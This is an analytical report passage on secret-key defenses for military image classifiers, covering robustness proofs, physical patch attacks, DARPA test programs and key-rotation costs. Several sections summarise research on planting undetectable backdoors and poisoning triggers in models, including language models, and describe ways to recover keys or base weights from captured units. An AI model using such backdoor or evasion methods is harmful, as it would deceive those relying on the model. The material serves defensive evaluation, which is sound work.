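Security proofs in cryptography are usually conditional. They show that anyone who could break the system could also solve a problem that experts have failed to solve efficiently for decades, such as finding the factors of a very large number. Each proof covers only the kind of break it defines, which for a cipher is usually telling encrypted data from random data without the key.

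None of the keyed image classifiers described earlier has such a proof, although several contain cryptographic parts. AprilPyone and Kiya's encryption method uses a cipher, for example, but a secure cipher only makes the encrypted values hard to read. An attacker who wants to fool the classifier needs a small change to the picture that changes the answer. The bypass network produced such changes for block shuffling without recovering the key, so a better way of generating the key wouldn't have helped.

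Encrypting the whole picture with a strong cipher wouldn't help either, because the network could no longer learn anything. If a network trained on such pictures could classify new encrypted pictures better than chance, the training program would have found a pattern in data that should look random without ever having the key, and that would break the cipher. A keyed classifier therefore works only if its keyed step lets through a good deal of information about the picture. AprilPyone and Kiya's method encrypts each brightness value separately, so equal values always give equal codes and the network can learn what the 256 codes mean.

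### Attacks that exist but are hard to find

A useful proof would have to count fooling the classifier as breaking the defense. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) does this with a game like those used in cryptography. A challenger trains a classifier and draws a test example. The attacker receives the example and its label, may query the classifier, and returns a version altered by no more than a set amount. The attacker wins if the classifier gives the altered version a wrong label without rejecting it. The classifier is computationally robust if no efficient attacker wins noticeably more often than a stated rate. An efficient attacker is one whose computation grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input.

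Garg and colleagues then use digital signatures to build a task with a classifier that passes this test, even though harmful alterations exist. Someone with a private signing key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the signing key.

1. Start with any task and any classifier $h$ for it, even one that is easy to fool.
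2. For each input $x$, the source of the data creates a new pair of keys and signs $x$.
3. The source attaches the signature $\sigma$ and the public key $vk$ to the input. It writes the public key in an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy for a reader to recover the key after many bits have changed.
4. The classifier recovers the public key and checks the signature:

$$h'(x,\sigma,vk) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } x \text{ under } vk \\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

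The budget limits how many bits the attacker may change, which leaves three options.

| What the attacker changes | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only the signature | The classifier gives the same label as before or rejects the input |
| The input $x$ | The attacker has to forge a new signature |
| The public key, to substitute one of the attacker's own | The code restores the original key unless the attacker exceeds the budget |

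An efficient attacker therefore succeeds about as often as $h$ errs on unaltered inputs. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find an alteration that fools $h$ and then try every signature until one is valid for the altered input. The signatures are short, so the altered input and its new signature stay within the budget.

The classifier holds no secret, because the signing keys stay with the source of the data, so an enemy who captured it would gain nothing from taking it apart. But the source has to sign the data before the enemy can change it, so the method doesn't carry over to pictures of vehicles, which the enemy can paint before any picture is taken. A camera could sign its pictures, which would stop someone from altering them on the way to the classifier, but it would also sign a picture of a painted truck. Signatures also reject every change, including harmless ones, whereas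 a classifier has to recognize the same truck in pictures that are never identical.

Garg and colleagues also build a task for systems that must always answer, such as a car reading a traffic sign. But the correct label in that task depends on whether the attached signature is valid, which has no counterpart in photographs. They leave open whether image classification can be made robust in this way.

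They also prove a result in the other direction. Suppose efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones against some classifier, and a program can generate the task's data efficiently. Then one can generate logic puzzles that almost always have a solution but that no efficient program can solve. Solving a puzzle means finding an alteration within the budget that fools the classifier. Most computer scientists believe that such puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it. A proof that efficient attackers cannot find a classifier's weak spots, even after reading the whole classifier, would therefore have to rest on an unproved assumption, as most proofs in cryptography do.

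### Where the key can be

A classifier that runs without outside help has to carry its key. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines the consequences for backdoors in language models, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave on inputs containing a trigger. The person who planted the backdoor knows the rule, and a defender who has the model tries to work it out. A keyed weapon's owner corresponds to the planter, and the enemy to the defender.

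Kaneko's result on locating the key covers two cases. If the system supplies the key with each input, the defender can read it there. Otherwise the key must have shaped the weights during training, and a defender with as many labeled examples as the planter used can run the same training procedure to get a rule that works about as well, without finding the key.

The proof needs several assumptions:

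- The defender has all the weights and everything else needed to run the model, including its settings.
- The model applies the rule itself and doesn't call on an outside service.
- The training procedure is public, apart from the rule.
- The rule influences training only through the labels of the examples. The starting weights and the other random choices don't depend on it. The planter may pick the kind of training inputs to suit the rule, but the backdoor then has to work on inputs of that same kind.
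- The defender can obtain labeled examples of the same kind as the planter's.

When the enemy has read the key and everything else on board (capture case 3), the first possibility applies, and the key gives no protection. This result assumes that the enemy can read everything, so it doesn't show how hard it is to get a key out of a protected chip.

Kaneko's proof doesn't apply when the enemy has copied only the weights (capture case 1). Without the key, the enemy can't run the whole system. The key also enters training through the scrambled pictures, not the labels, and the enemy has no labeled pictures scrambled in the same way. The proof therefore doesn't show that an enemy can always recover a keyed classifier from its weights, but it also gives the owner no assurance that the enemy can't.

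Even where the proof applies, it guarantees only that the recovered rule agrees with the original on ordinary inputs. An attacker cares about rare, altered inputs, and the bypass attack on LINAC fell short on those.

The proof also implies that a planter can't use training labels to install a rule that is too hard to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the key was a single secret position in the text, the planter's and defender's success rates rose together. When recovering the key meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

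### Secrets that stay hidden in weights

A planter can get around Kaneko's result by tampering with something other than the labels, such as the random numbers that start the training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already shown how. Its planter holds a backdoor key and can change the classifier's answer for any input by altering the input slightly.

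The first method in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works with any classifier. It adds a hidden signature check, so that only someone with the signing key can create an input that triggers the backdoor. Without the key, someone who can only query the classifier and its backdoored copy cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ. This guarantee doesn't cover an enemy who can read the weights and might notice the extra check.

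The second method does cover such an enemy, but only for simple networks, including one type with a single hidden layer whose weights are random. The planter uses the normal training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. An inspector who could tell the resulting network from an untampered one could also solve problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

A secret can therefore stay hidden in a model's weights even from someone who has read them all. This doesn't give the owner a defense, because the backdoor adds a way to fool the classifier and removes none of the existing ones. The proof also doesn't cover deep image classifiers like those in the keyed designs.

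The result matters more to a buyer whose contractor trains the network. If someone can plant such a backdoor through a training method that produces perfectly robust classifiers, they can create a classifier that anyone with the backdoor key can fool on every input and that no efficient test can tell from a robust one. The tests for keyed defenses described earlier can expose a weak design but can't rule out such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers and require proof that the contractor used them correctly. They also show that adding noise to each input can neutralize a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the planter alters inputs.

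### A detector with secret bits

*Provable Adversarial Detection*, by a group at Fujitsu, comes closest to a proof for a keyed image defense. The system tries to detect altered pictures using one secret bit per pixel value. It multiplies each value, which lies between 0 and 1, by a power of ten and rounds it up or down to a neighboring prime, depending on the secret bit. With a multiplier of 100, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41 after dividing by 100 again.

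The detector then finds the reference pictures closest to the new one, once by the numbers a neural network computes from each picture and once by their rounded pixels. It measures how differently the two groups are arranged. An alteration that fools the network should change the network's numbers a lot and the rounded pixels only a little, so this difference should grow.

The main theorem gives a lower limit on the mismatch for an altered picture:

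$$\text{mismatch} \;\ge\; 2\theta(1-\theta)\,\big(\gamma - D\big)_+^2$$

Here $\gamma$ is the gap between the altered picture's nearer and farther neighbors in the network's space, $\theta$ is the share of farther neighbors, and $D$ is the spread of its neighbors among the rounded pictures. The plus sign means the limit is zero when $D$ is larger than $\gamma$, so the theorem guarantees nothing against an attacker who keeps $\gamma$ below $D$.

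Another theorem gives a lower bound on the difference between the mismatches of clean and altered pictures. The bound is a term that grows with the number of pixel values, minus the square of the clean pictures' spread in the rounded space. The paper's upper limit on that square can grow just as fast, so a larger picture doesn't ensure that the bound is above zero.

These are theorems about geometry, and they assume no limit on the attacker's computing power. They depend on assumptions about how the network responds to small changes, but they don't require the bits to stay secret. If the assumptions held for a particular weapon, the guarantee would still hold after an attacker read the bits.

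The secret bits probably contribute little in practice too. With a multiplier of 10,000, neighboring primes are at most 36 apart, so a bit changes a pixel by at most 0.0036, less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With a multiplier of 100 million, the largest gap is 220, and a bit changes a pixel by at most about two millionths of the range. The detector's average accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7% for multipliers from 1,000 to 100 million, so it evidently works almost as well when the rounding barely changes the picture.

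In the designers' adaptive tests, the attackers knew everything except the bits. They looked for alterations that fooled the classifier while keeping the picture's measurements close to the original's, on average over the possible bits. Detection accuracy against these attacks was 84% to 90% on three sets of small images, compared with more than 95% against 12 of 13 ordinary attacks. Random guessing would score about 50%. The attackers didn't optimize directly against the detector's final score, so a more direct attack might do better.

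False alarms are also a problem. Judging by the published figures for one gradient attack on CIFAR-10, the detector flagged about 3% of clean pictures, assuming equal numbers of clean and altered ones. That is three times the limit that Shumailov and colleagues set for their activation alarms.

### Attacks that would work under any key

Some tasks may allow no defense at all, with or without a key. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every learnable yes-or-no classification task allows at least one of three things:

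- **A watermark.** The owner can plant secret questions that anyone using a copy of the model will answer badly, which helps to prove that the copy was stolen.
- **An adversarial defense.** The defender hands over the whole model, and the attacker sends back a batch of inputs. The defender either makes few errors on them or detects the attack, and raises no alarm on ordinary inputs.
- **A transferable attack.** The attacker can produce inputs that look like ordinary data and cause frequent errors in every model that a defender with similar resources could train.

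If recognizing vehicles allowed a transferable attack, re-keying would be useless because the attack would also fool the re-keyed network. An alarm wouldn't help either, since the inputs would look ordinary. The theorem doesn't show which of the three applies to photographs. It also sets no limit on how much the attacker may change an input, so it doesn't match the usual tests, which limit changes to the pixels.

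Głuch and colleagues construct only one transferable attack, for an artificial task. A line divides a circle in two, and the model has to tell which side each point is on. Half of the points arrive encrypted, in a form that allows computation without decryption. The attacker estimates where the line runs, chooses points very close to it and encrypts them. A defender makes many errors on these points but can't tell that they are unusually hard. Głuch and colleagues also show that tasks with sufficiently simple rules always allow a defense, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

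The general theorem is much weaker, because its defense covers only attackers whose computing power is below roughly the square root of the defender's. One modern graphics processor can perform 10¹⁸ operations in a few hours at most. Against an attacker who can perform that many, the defender would need about 10³⁶ operations, which would take a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second some 30 billion years.

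## Judging whether laboratory results apply to a weapon's sensors

Nearly all accuracy figures for keyed defenses come from classifiers that name the one object in a still image, often only 32 by 32 pixels, after an attacker has slightly changed the stored pixel values.

A weapon has the harder job of finding vehicles in a large video frame, marking where each one is, and following it from frame to frame. Its images may come from an infrared camera or a radar. The enemy usually can't change the pixel values directly, so it has to change the vehicle or its surroundings.

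An enemy who could edit the pixels inside a working weapon would have little reason to use adversarial examples. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study of the risk to US military systems, excludes such attacks because the enemy would first have to break into the network and could then do worse damage. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defense the first line of defense against probably most adversarial attacks. The published tests therefore measure an attack that a weapon is unlikely to face, and a buyer has to work out what the results imply about paint, decoys and smoke.

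The gap extends beyond keyed defenses. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri reviewed 237 papers in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, and 158 dealt with computer vision in general rather than with vehicles or robots. They warn that when a machine acts on visual input, one perception error can spread into planning and steering, an effect that tests on still images rarely capture.

### Smaller targets and fewer colors

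Scrambling reduces accuracy more when position matters. Ito, AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), in *Protecting Semantic Segmentation Models by Using Block-wise Image Encryption with Secret Key*, applied the three block transformations to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. They trained on 1,318 photographs resized to 256 by 256 pixels. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes, so 1 is perfect. Without a key, the network scored 0.708.

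| Block | Shuffling | Bit flipping | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.660 | 0.622 | 0.527 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.594 | 0.570 | 0.494 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.472 | 0.517 | 0.465 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.296 | 0.433 | 0.344 |

Encryption with 4-by-4 blocks lowered the score by 30%, whereas on CIFAR-10 classification it had lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Ito and colleagues wanted to stop thieves from using a stolen model and didn't attack the network with altered pictures. But they found that with small blocks, the networks that used shuffling and flipping still worked fairly well on unscrambled pictures and with wrong keys, which suggests that the key protects little.

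Scrambling should reduce accuracy more for distant targets. A truck that fills a CIFAR-10 picture spans eight 4-by-4-pixel blocks. A truck 12 pixels long in a video frame spans about three, so scrambling within the blocks destroys most of what distinguishes it from a shed. A maker would have to measure the loss of accuracy at the ranges where the weapon must recognize its target.

Infrared cameras usually record one brightness value per pixel, and radar images are commonly gray too, which reduces the number of possible keys. A 4-by-4 block then has 16 values instead of 48, so shuffling has 16!, or about 2 × 10¹³, orders instead of about 10⁶¹. At the thousand guesses a second per machine assumed earlier, a million machines could try them all in under six hours. Flipping and encryption have only 12,870 patterns each, which one machine could try in 13 seconds. Larger blocks would restore the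 number of keys but reduce accuracy more.

### Which physical attacks a key could hinder

The attack most like the laboratory ones is a printed pattern, often called an adversarial patch, which the enemy sticks on a vehicle or lays beside it. The enemy looks for the pattern $p$ that does the most damage on average over many views:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(t(A(x,p,s),K)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

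Here $A$ places the pattern in picture $x$ at a size, angle and brightness given by $s$. The formula averages over viewing conditions in the same way that attacks on random defenses average over the defense's random choices. It also includes the key $K$, so an enemy who has only the weights can't compute the gradient exactly and has to use a bypass network, a surrogate or a public network instead. If the key helps at all, it helps by preventing this exact calculation.

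Block shuffling probably helps less outdoors than in the laboratory. A camera blurs fine print, so a pattern that works at a distance must use fairly large patches of color. Suppose a gray printed square with brightness 120 covers a whole 4-by-4 block. All 48 values in the block are 120, so shuffling them with any key leaves the block unchanged. An enemy without the key can therefore feed such blocks straight into the captured network and compute how the loss depends on each block's brightness.

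In the field, the printed squares won't line up with the blocks, so the system will scramble the blocks that straddle the squares' edges. But a square 16 pixels wide always contains at least nine whole blocks, which cover more than half its area. The rest of the scene still reaches the network scrambled, so the enemy's gradient is only approximate. The earlier experiment with enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures is consistent with this. Bit flipping, encryption and LINAC change even uniform blocks, so this shortcut doesn't work on them.

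A secret key doesn't protect against measures that change what any observer would see, such as smoke or camouflage nets. The enemy can use these without capturing a weapon, and if a truck's outline never reaches the sensor, no later processing can recover it.

| What the enemy does | What the enemy needs | Could a key help? |
|---|---|---|
| Prints a pattern computed from captured weights | The weights | Perhaps, but coarse patterns may get past shuffling |
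| Prints a pattern computed on public networks | Nothing from the weapon | Only if the keyed network has different weak spots |
| Sets out decoy vehicles | An idea of what the weapon looks for | No |
| Uses smoke, nets or a changed outline | Nothing | No |
| Reflects or transmits false radar signals | Knowledge of the radar | No |

Militaries are working on the measures in the lower rows. In a US Air Force trial in March and April 2026, small drones flew more than 300 sorties against sites protected by camouflage, concealment and deception, including products that anyone can buy. EIN Presswire's *Kansas, North Dakota Battle Labs Evaluate Passive Defense Against sUAS* reports that the trial covered visual, infrared and thermal reconnaissance, but it gives no success rates.

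### A Jeep filmed from a drone

The RAND study includes a field test of printed patterns. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep through scrub and desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They used three object detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead pictures, and gave the attacker full knowledge of all three detectors. When they added the patterns to stored pictures, all three detection rates fell to nearly zero.

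Printed patterns did much less. From about 100 feet, they could make a detector identify the Jeep as two objects. Higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. The test involved one vehicle and one camera, and the detectors had no category for Jeeps. One of them often labeled the Jeep a building even without a pattern. The result is good evidence that digital tests overstate what an enemy can do with printed patterns, but the 100-foot limit depends on the lens and the size of the pattern.

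Zhang and colleagues infer that hiding something from a surveillance aircraft would take patterns the size of football fields. They add that if a pattern hid a moving vehicle in 99% of frames, a detector running at 30 frames a second would still find it every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. That assumes the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame. A pattern seen from nearly the same angle probably fools the detector in many consecutive frames, so the real gaps could be longer.

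A weapon also differs from a surveillance aircraft because it flies toward its target. With the drone's camera, a missile moving at 250 meters a second would cover the last 100 feet in about four frames, too late for a pattern to matter much. A small attack drone at 20 meters a second would take about 45 frames. The study is therefore more reassuring about aircraft that watch from far away than about slow drones that fly close to their targets.

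RAND's proposed countermeasures need no secret. The system can resize each frame to several scales and combine the detections, because a pattern that works at one scale seldom works at all of them. It can also compare readings from different sensors, since paint that fools a camera won't fool a radar.

Systems that combine sensors can still fail. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, but its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, and discarded her earlier track each time.

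#### Radar

For radar, the study simulated metal corner reflectors about a foot wide, which show up as bright spots. Putting a reflector on each vehicle lowered the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding and naming vehicles, from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on pictures with reflectors brought the score back to 56. Retraining therefore taught the detector to recognize vehicles under reflectors, at least for reflectors placed in the same way, which changing a key would not have done.

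A transmitter that sends false radar echoes could fool a human analyst as well as a network, so Zhang and colleagues see no reason for an enemy who has one to use it only for adversarial noise.

#### What secrecy was worth

The same study tried to measure how much an attacker gains from knowing more about the model, using a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 73% clean accuracy and a one-step gradient attack. The attack cut accuracy to 8% when the attacker had the weights, and to 18% when the attacker had no access to the weights, architecture or training data. Secrecy therefore raised this classifier's accuracy under attack by only 10 points, and it would be useless at either accuracy.

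The researchers also tried a keyless version of re-keying, in which the owner trains several models and replaces the one in service if an enemy steals it. They divided the training data among three models to make them differ, but this weakened each one. Accuracy under the attack without inside knowledge fell from 18% to between 10% and 12%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested pixel shuffling, which cut the classifier's accuracy by 20%. They concluded that scrambling makes attacks much less effective if the attacker can't easily copy it, however much the attacker knows about the model. The bypass attack contradicts this, at least for block shuffling, because it didn't require the attacker to copy the scrambling.

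### Military test programs

The best-known official work is the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program, funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, the agency set up the program partly because robustness tests often used simplistic measures that might have little to do with security. GARD produced public tools, including a testbed called Armory and a collection of pictures of printed patches for testing object detectors.

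In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, a patch attack on an object detector succeeded on 99% of 100 test images, with or without a defense. A second attack succeeded on 56% without the defense and 61% with it. These are baseline results for one defense and don't involve a key, but they are a reminder that a method can score reasonably well against pixel noise and do nothing against patches.

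DARPA's GARD program was ending in 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA had passed some of the program's tools to the Pentagon's AI office and that the 2025 budget proposal included no more money for GARD.

Its successor in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests whole vehicles and drones instead of developing defenses. DARPA's *SABER* says that adversarial attacks have not yet been practically demonstrated in operational settings and that the risk to fielded systems is largely unknown. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. He planned nine months of exercises with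 driverless ground vehicles, then the same with drones.

SABER is still under way. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, so the work will probably run into 2028. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any exercise results yet.

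SABER's design suits tests of secret-key defenses. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the attacking team will get different amounts of information about the system, to show how much access matters. The attacking team must also handle several sensors at once, such as the color and thermal cameras on the drone. A test of a keyed weapon could give one team the weights and another team both the weights and the key, and have each print its best pattern. The difference between their results would show how much the key helps in the field. The testers would also need to test a random pattern of the same size, because any large, bright object might distract a detector.

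Such a test is still needed when a person approves each shot. OKdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* describes driverless vehicles that search for targets on their own, send an operator a cropped picture of each one, and fire only with the operator's permission. The operator might notice that a supposed tank is a decoy, but if an adversarial pattern hides a truck from the detector, the operator gets no picture to check.

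### Adversarial training as the comparison

The main defense without a secret is adversarial training, which minimizes the loss under the worst alteration within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Testers give the attacker all of the model's weights, so capturing the weapon doesn't invalidate the score. Tekeste and colleagues regard RobustBench, a public benchmark for defenses against adversarial attacks, as a milestone in making results comparable across defenses.

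Adversarial training has improved since the first keyed designs appeared. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, the fast version that AprilPyone and Kiya used for comparison in 2020 had a robust accuracy of about 46%, and the best networks that Iijima and colleagues cited in 2024 had about 71%. A buyer should compare the keyed design with the latest robust and clean accuracy on RobustBench, not with the weaker networks in older papers.

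Scores for adversarially trained networks don't transfer to the field any better than scores for keyed defenses do. A network trained to resist changes of 8/255 to every pixel has not been trained on patches that change a few hundred pixels completely. The developer can put patches or reflectors into the training images instead, as RAND did for radar, but has to guess which ones the enemy will use.

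A key could in principle add to adversarial training. Shuffling moves an attacker's changes around without making them larger or smaller:

$$\|Q(x+\delta)-Qx\|_\infty = \|Q\delta\|_\infty = \|\delta\|_\infty$$

Shuffling pixels and flipping their bits both preserve the size of an attacker's change to each pixel. A developer can therefore adversarially train a network on shuffled pictures with a budget of 8/255, and whatever robustness it learns remains if the enemy reads the key. The encryption method does not preserve the size of changes, because its cipher can turn one step of brightness into a jump across most of the range.

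The key probably adds little, however. To help, it would have to make an alteration computed on one unit fail on another, but alterations prepared on adversarially trained networks transferred unusually well in the tests described earlier, which suggests that such networks share many weak spots. In a network whose patch embedding fits the shuffled blocks, the key has no effect on ordinary training, as shown earlier. It has no effect on adversarial training either, because the shuffle doesn't change which alterations fall within the budget.

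Sitawarin and colleagues found that the adversarially trained networks they compared on CIFAR-10 did better without fresh random transforms than with them, which is a discouraging precedent for secret-key defenses.

To test whether a key improves on adversarial training alone, a maker could adversarially train the same network with and without a key, then attack both versions with every method that doesn't need the key, including a bypass network for the keyed version. The key would have to raise robust accuracy in that test by more than the scrambling lowers clean accuracy, and then also improve robust accuracy at least somewhat against printed patterns.

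## Changing keys across deployed weapons

If an enemy reads the key of a captured weapon, the owner can re-key the units still in service. Re-keying a radio takes seconds, but a keyed classifier's weights fit only one key, so the owner has to train and test new weights and install them in every unit that shared the old key. The cross-key tests described earlier show whether attacks made against the old key fail against the new one.

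### How armies replace radio keys

Armies have long experience changing communication keys. A modern radio key is a random number, often 256 bits long, and an operator can load it through a cable from a handheld device. All the radios that communicate with one another hold the same key. Each key is valid for a set period, often a day, a week or a month, and then the whole group switches to the next key at an agreed time. Operators usually receive several keys in advance, so a switch doesn't have to wait for a delivery.

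A network controller can also send a new key by radio, which is called over-the-air re-keying. The controller encrypts the new key with a second key that the radios already hold and that serves only to encrypt other keys. When soldiers lose a radio, they report it, and the controller decides whether the enemy could have read the key. If so, the group switches to a new key early, and the controller does not send that key to the lost radio. Many military radios have a control that erases every key at once.

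Much of this carries over to keyed classifiers. A fixed validity period limits the damage from a capture that nobody noticed, and having only a few units share a key limits how many units one capture exposes. The owner keeps a stock of trained and tested models instead of a stock of future keys. Reporting losses promptly matters just as much.

Most of the differences between radios and classifiers put classifiers at a disadvantage. A 256-bit radio key takes up 32 bytes, while the vision transformer that MaungMaung and colleagues tuned for each key takes up about 346 megabytes, about 11 million times as much. Any random number makes a good radio key, but the tests of activation alarms showed that some classifier keys work better than others. A new radio key is unrelated to the old one, whereas two classifiers trained on the same pictures may share weaknesses.

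Weapons with old and new keys can fly side by side because each one classifies images on its own, whereas radios must switch keys together or they can't communicate. The owner can therefore re-key a few dozen weapons, watch how they perform, and then re-key the rest.

### What a new key costs to train

The published designs differ widely in how much training they need for each key, as the table shows. File sizes assume four bytes per weight, and the sizes of the two ResNets are the standard ones.

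| Design | Training for one key | Weights replaced | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block scrambling, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 200 passes through 50,000 pictures | 11 million | 45 MB |
| Block scrambling, ResNet50 on ImageNet | 15 passes through 1.28 million pictures | 26 million | 102 MB |
| Secret first and last layers, ImageNet | 1 pass through 1.28 million pictures | 0.88 million | 3.5 MB |
| Vision transformer, full tuning, ImageNet | 60 processor-hours | 87 million | 346 MB |
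| Vision transformer, LoRA, ImageNet | 20 processor-hours | 1.4 million | 5.5 MB |

AprilPyone and Kiya needed only 15 training passes on ImageNet because they started from a network already trained on ordinary pictures. Those passes covered about 19 million pictures, while their 200 passes on CIFAR-10 covered 10 million much smaller ones. Training LINAC took 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10, with a far bigger network.

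The two designs with small files have the clearest weaknesses. The secret layers have low clean accuracy, and LoRA is vulnerable to guessed-key attacks. Full tuning of the transformer is the cheapest design without either problem, at $120 per key, assuming a processor-hour costs $2. Training a weapon's detector would probably cost several times more, because the detector has to search large video frames instead of naming one object in a small picture.

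The owner also needs the labeled pictures, the training program and suitable computers for as long as the weapon is in service, which may be decades. If only the contractor has them, the owner depends on the contractor for every new key.

#### A cheap rotation that doesn't help here

Duan and colleagues' keyed design, which protects stored weights from tampering, allows keys to be changed without training. A protected processor uses the old secret values to restore the original weights, then draws new values, applies them to the weights, and adds a new error-correcting code. The secret values for one device take up between tens of kilobytes and just under a megabyte.

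Every old attack still works after this rotation, as with the four-pixel unit whose owner reordered the weights to match a new key. A buyer who reads that a product supports "key rotation without retraining" should ask which threat the rotation protects against.

#### Families that differ by a small correction

With LoRA, the weight table of a layer in family $i$ is

$$W_i = W_0 + A_iB_i$$

where $W_0$ is the base that all families share and $A_iB_i$ is the family's small correction ($A_i$ has only 16 columns and $B_i$ only 16 rows). The maker usually adds the correction into the base before installing the weights, so a captured unit holds only the sum $W_i$.

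An enemy with units from several families can separate the original weights $W_0$ from each family's small correction. The enemy first averages the captured tables to estimate $W_0$. For each table, the enemy then finds the small correction that best explains its difference from the estimate and subtracts that correction from the table. Averaging the results gives a new estimate, and the process repeats. *LoREnc* (2026), a paper on protecting models stored on devices, cites an attack called Spectral DeTuning that recovers the original weights in roughly this way.

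The enemy gains nothing by recovering the base if it is a public network, as it was in the tests by MaungMaung and colleagues. But a military might train a secret base on its own pictures and give each family a correction that takes little computing to train. After capturing a few weapons, the enemy could then recover the base and tune copies of it with guessed keys, the attack that defeated the LoRA networks. Full tuning also starts every family from the same base, but it changes all the weights, so this particular method shouldn't work on it.

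### How long the other units stay exposed

After a capture, the units that share the lost key stay exposed until they receive new weights:

$$T = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{build}} + t_{\text{test}} + t_{\text{install}}$$

The values below are assumptions, chosen only to show how the sum behaves.

| Step | New model made after the capture | Model built and tested in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the capture | 3 days | 3 days |
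| Build the model | 1 day | 0 |
| Test it | 10 days | 0 |
| Install it in every unit | 14 days | 14 days |
| Total | 28 days | 17 days |

Faster training would barely change the total, since training takes one of the 28 days. Preparing models in advance saves 11 days, and almost all the remaining time is then spent reaching the weapons. These totals are for the last unit to be updated. If technicians work through the units at a steady rate, the average unit waits 7 days for installation instead of 14, so it is exposed for 21 days, or 10 if the models are prepared in advance.

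Suppose a force has 12,000 drones. If they all share a key, one capture exposes all of them. If they are split into 24 equal families, each with its own key, one capture exposes 500. If drones stay exposed for an average of 21 days, the total exposure is 252,000 drone-days with a single key and 10,500 with 24 families. Having replacement models ready shortens the average to 10 days, which reduces the total for 24 families to 5,000 drone-days.

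A ready-made model tested in January will not have been trained on the vehicles and camouflage that appear in June, so the owner would have to refresh the stock. Someone who steals a spare model also has its weights before the first unit flies with them, so the owner should store the spare models and their keys in different places, under different people's control.

The assumption that noticing a capture takes three days may be the weakest one. When a drone disappears over enemy territory, its owner seldom knows whether it was destroyed or captured. Treating every loss as a capture would be safest, but a force that loses drones every day would then have to re-key constantly.

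With a fixed validity period, the owner replaces keys even if a capture goes unnoticed. If every family's key changes every 90 days, an unnoticed capture happens on average 45 days before the next change. At that rate, 24 families would require 96 new models a year. Full tuning would take 5,760 processor-hours, or 15 days on 16 processors. Testing would take 960 days at the assumed 10 days per model, so the owner would need three test teams working all year.

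### How many units should share a key

Shumailov and colleagues suggest several dozen key families for mass-market devices and rule out a separate key for each cheap unit, but they don't calculate the number of families. That number may depend as much on how many distinct keys are available as on money, since an attack on a model with one key can also work on a model with a key that is too similar.

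MaungMaung and colleagues argue for the other extreme, one key per device. Phones and cars increasingly run their own classifiers, and tuning an existing network makes each extra key affordable. How much the cost matters depends on the price of the device. Spending $120 on training is far too much for a $5 sensor and a large addition to the price of a $500 drone, but it would be negligible for a missile that costs several hundred thousand dollars. If 500 drones share a key, the cost is 24 cents each. Training models for 12,000 separate keys would take 720,000 processor-hours, or a month on 1,000 processors, which a rich country could afford.

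#### Many captures

The figure of 500 exposed drones holds for one capture. If the enemy captures $c$ units before the owner can replace any keys, and they come at random from $n$ equal families in a force of $N$ units, the expected number of units whose key the enemy has is

$$N\left(1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^{c}\right)$$

For 12,000 drones this gives the following numbers, assuming that the enemy manages to read the key in every captured unit.

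| Captured units | One key | 24 families | 240 families | One key per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 500 | 50 | 1 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 2,300 | 250 | 5 |
| 24 | 12,000 | 7,700 | 1,140 | 24 |
| 100 | 12,000 | 11,800 | 4,100 | 100 |

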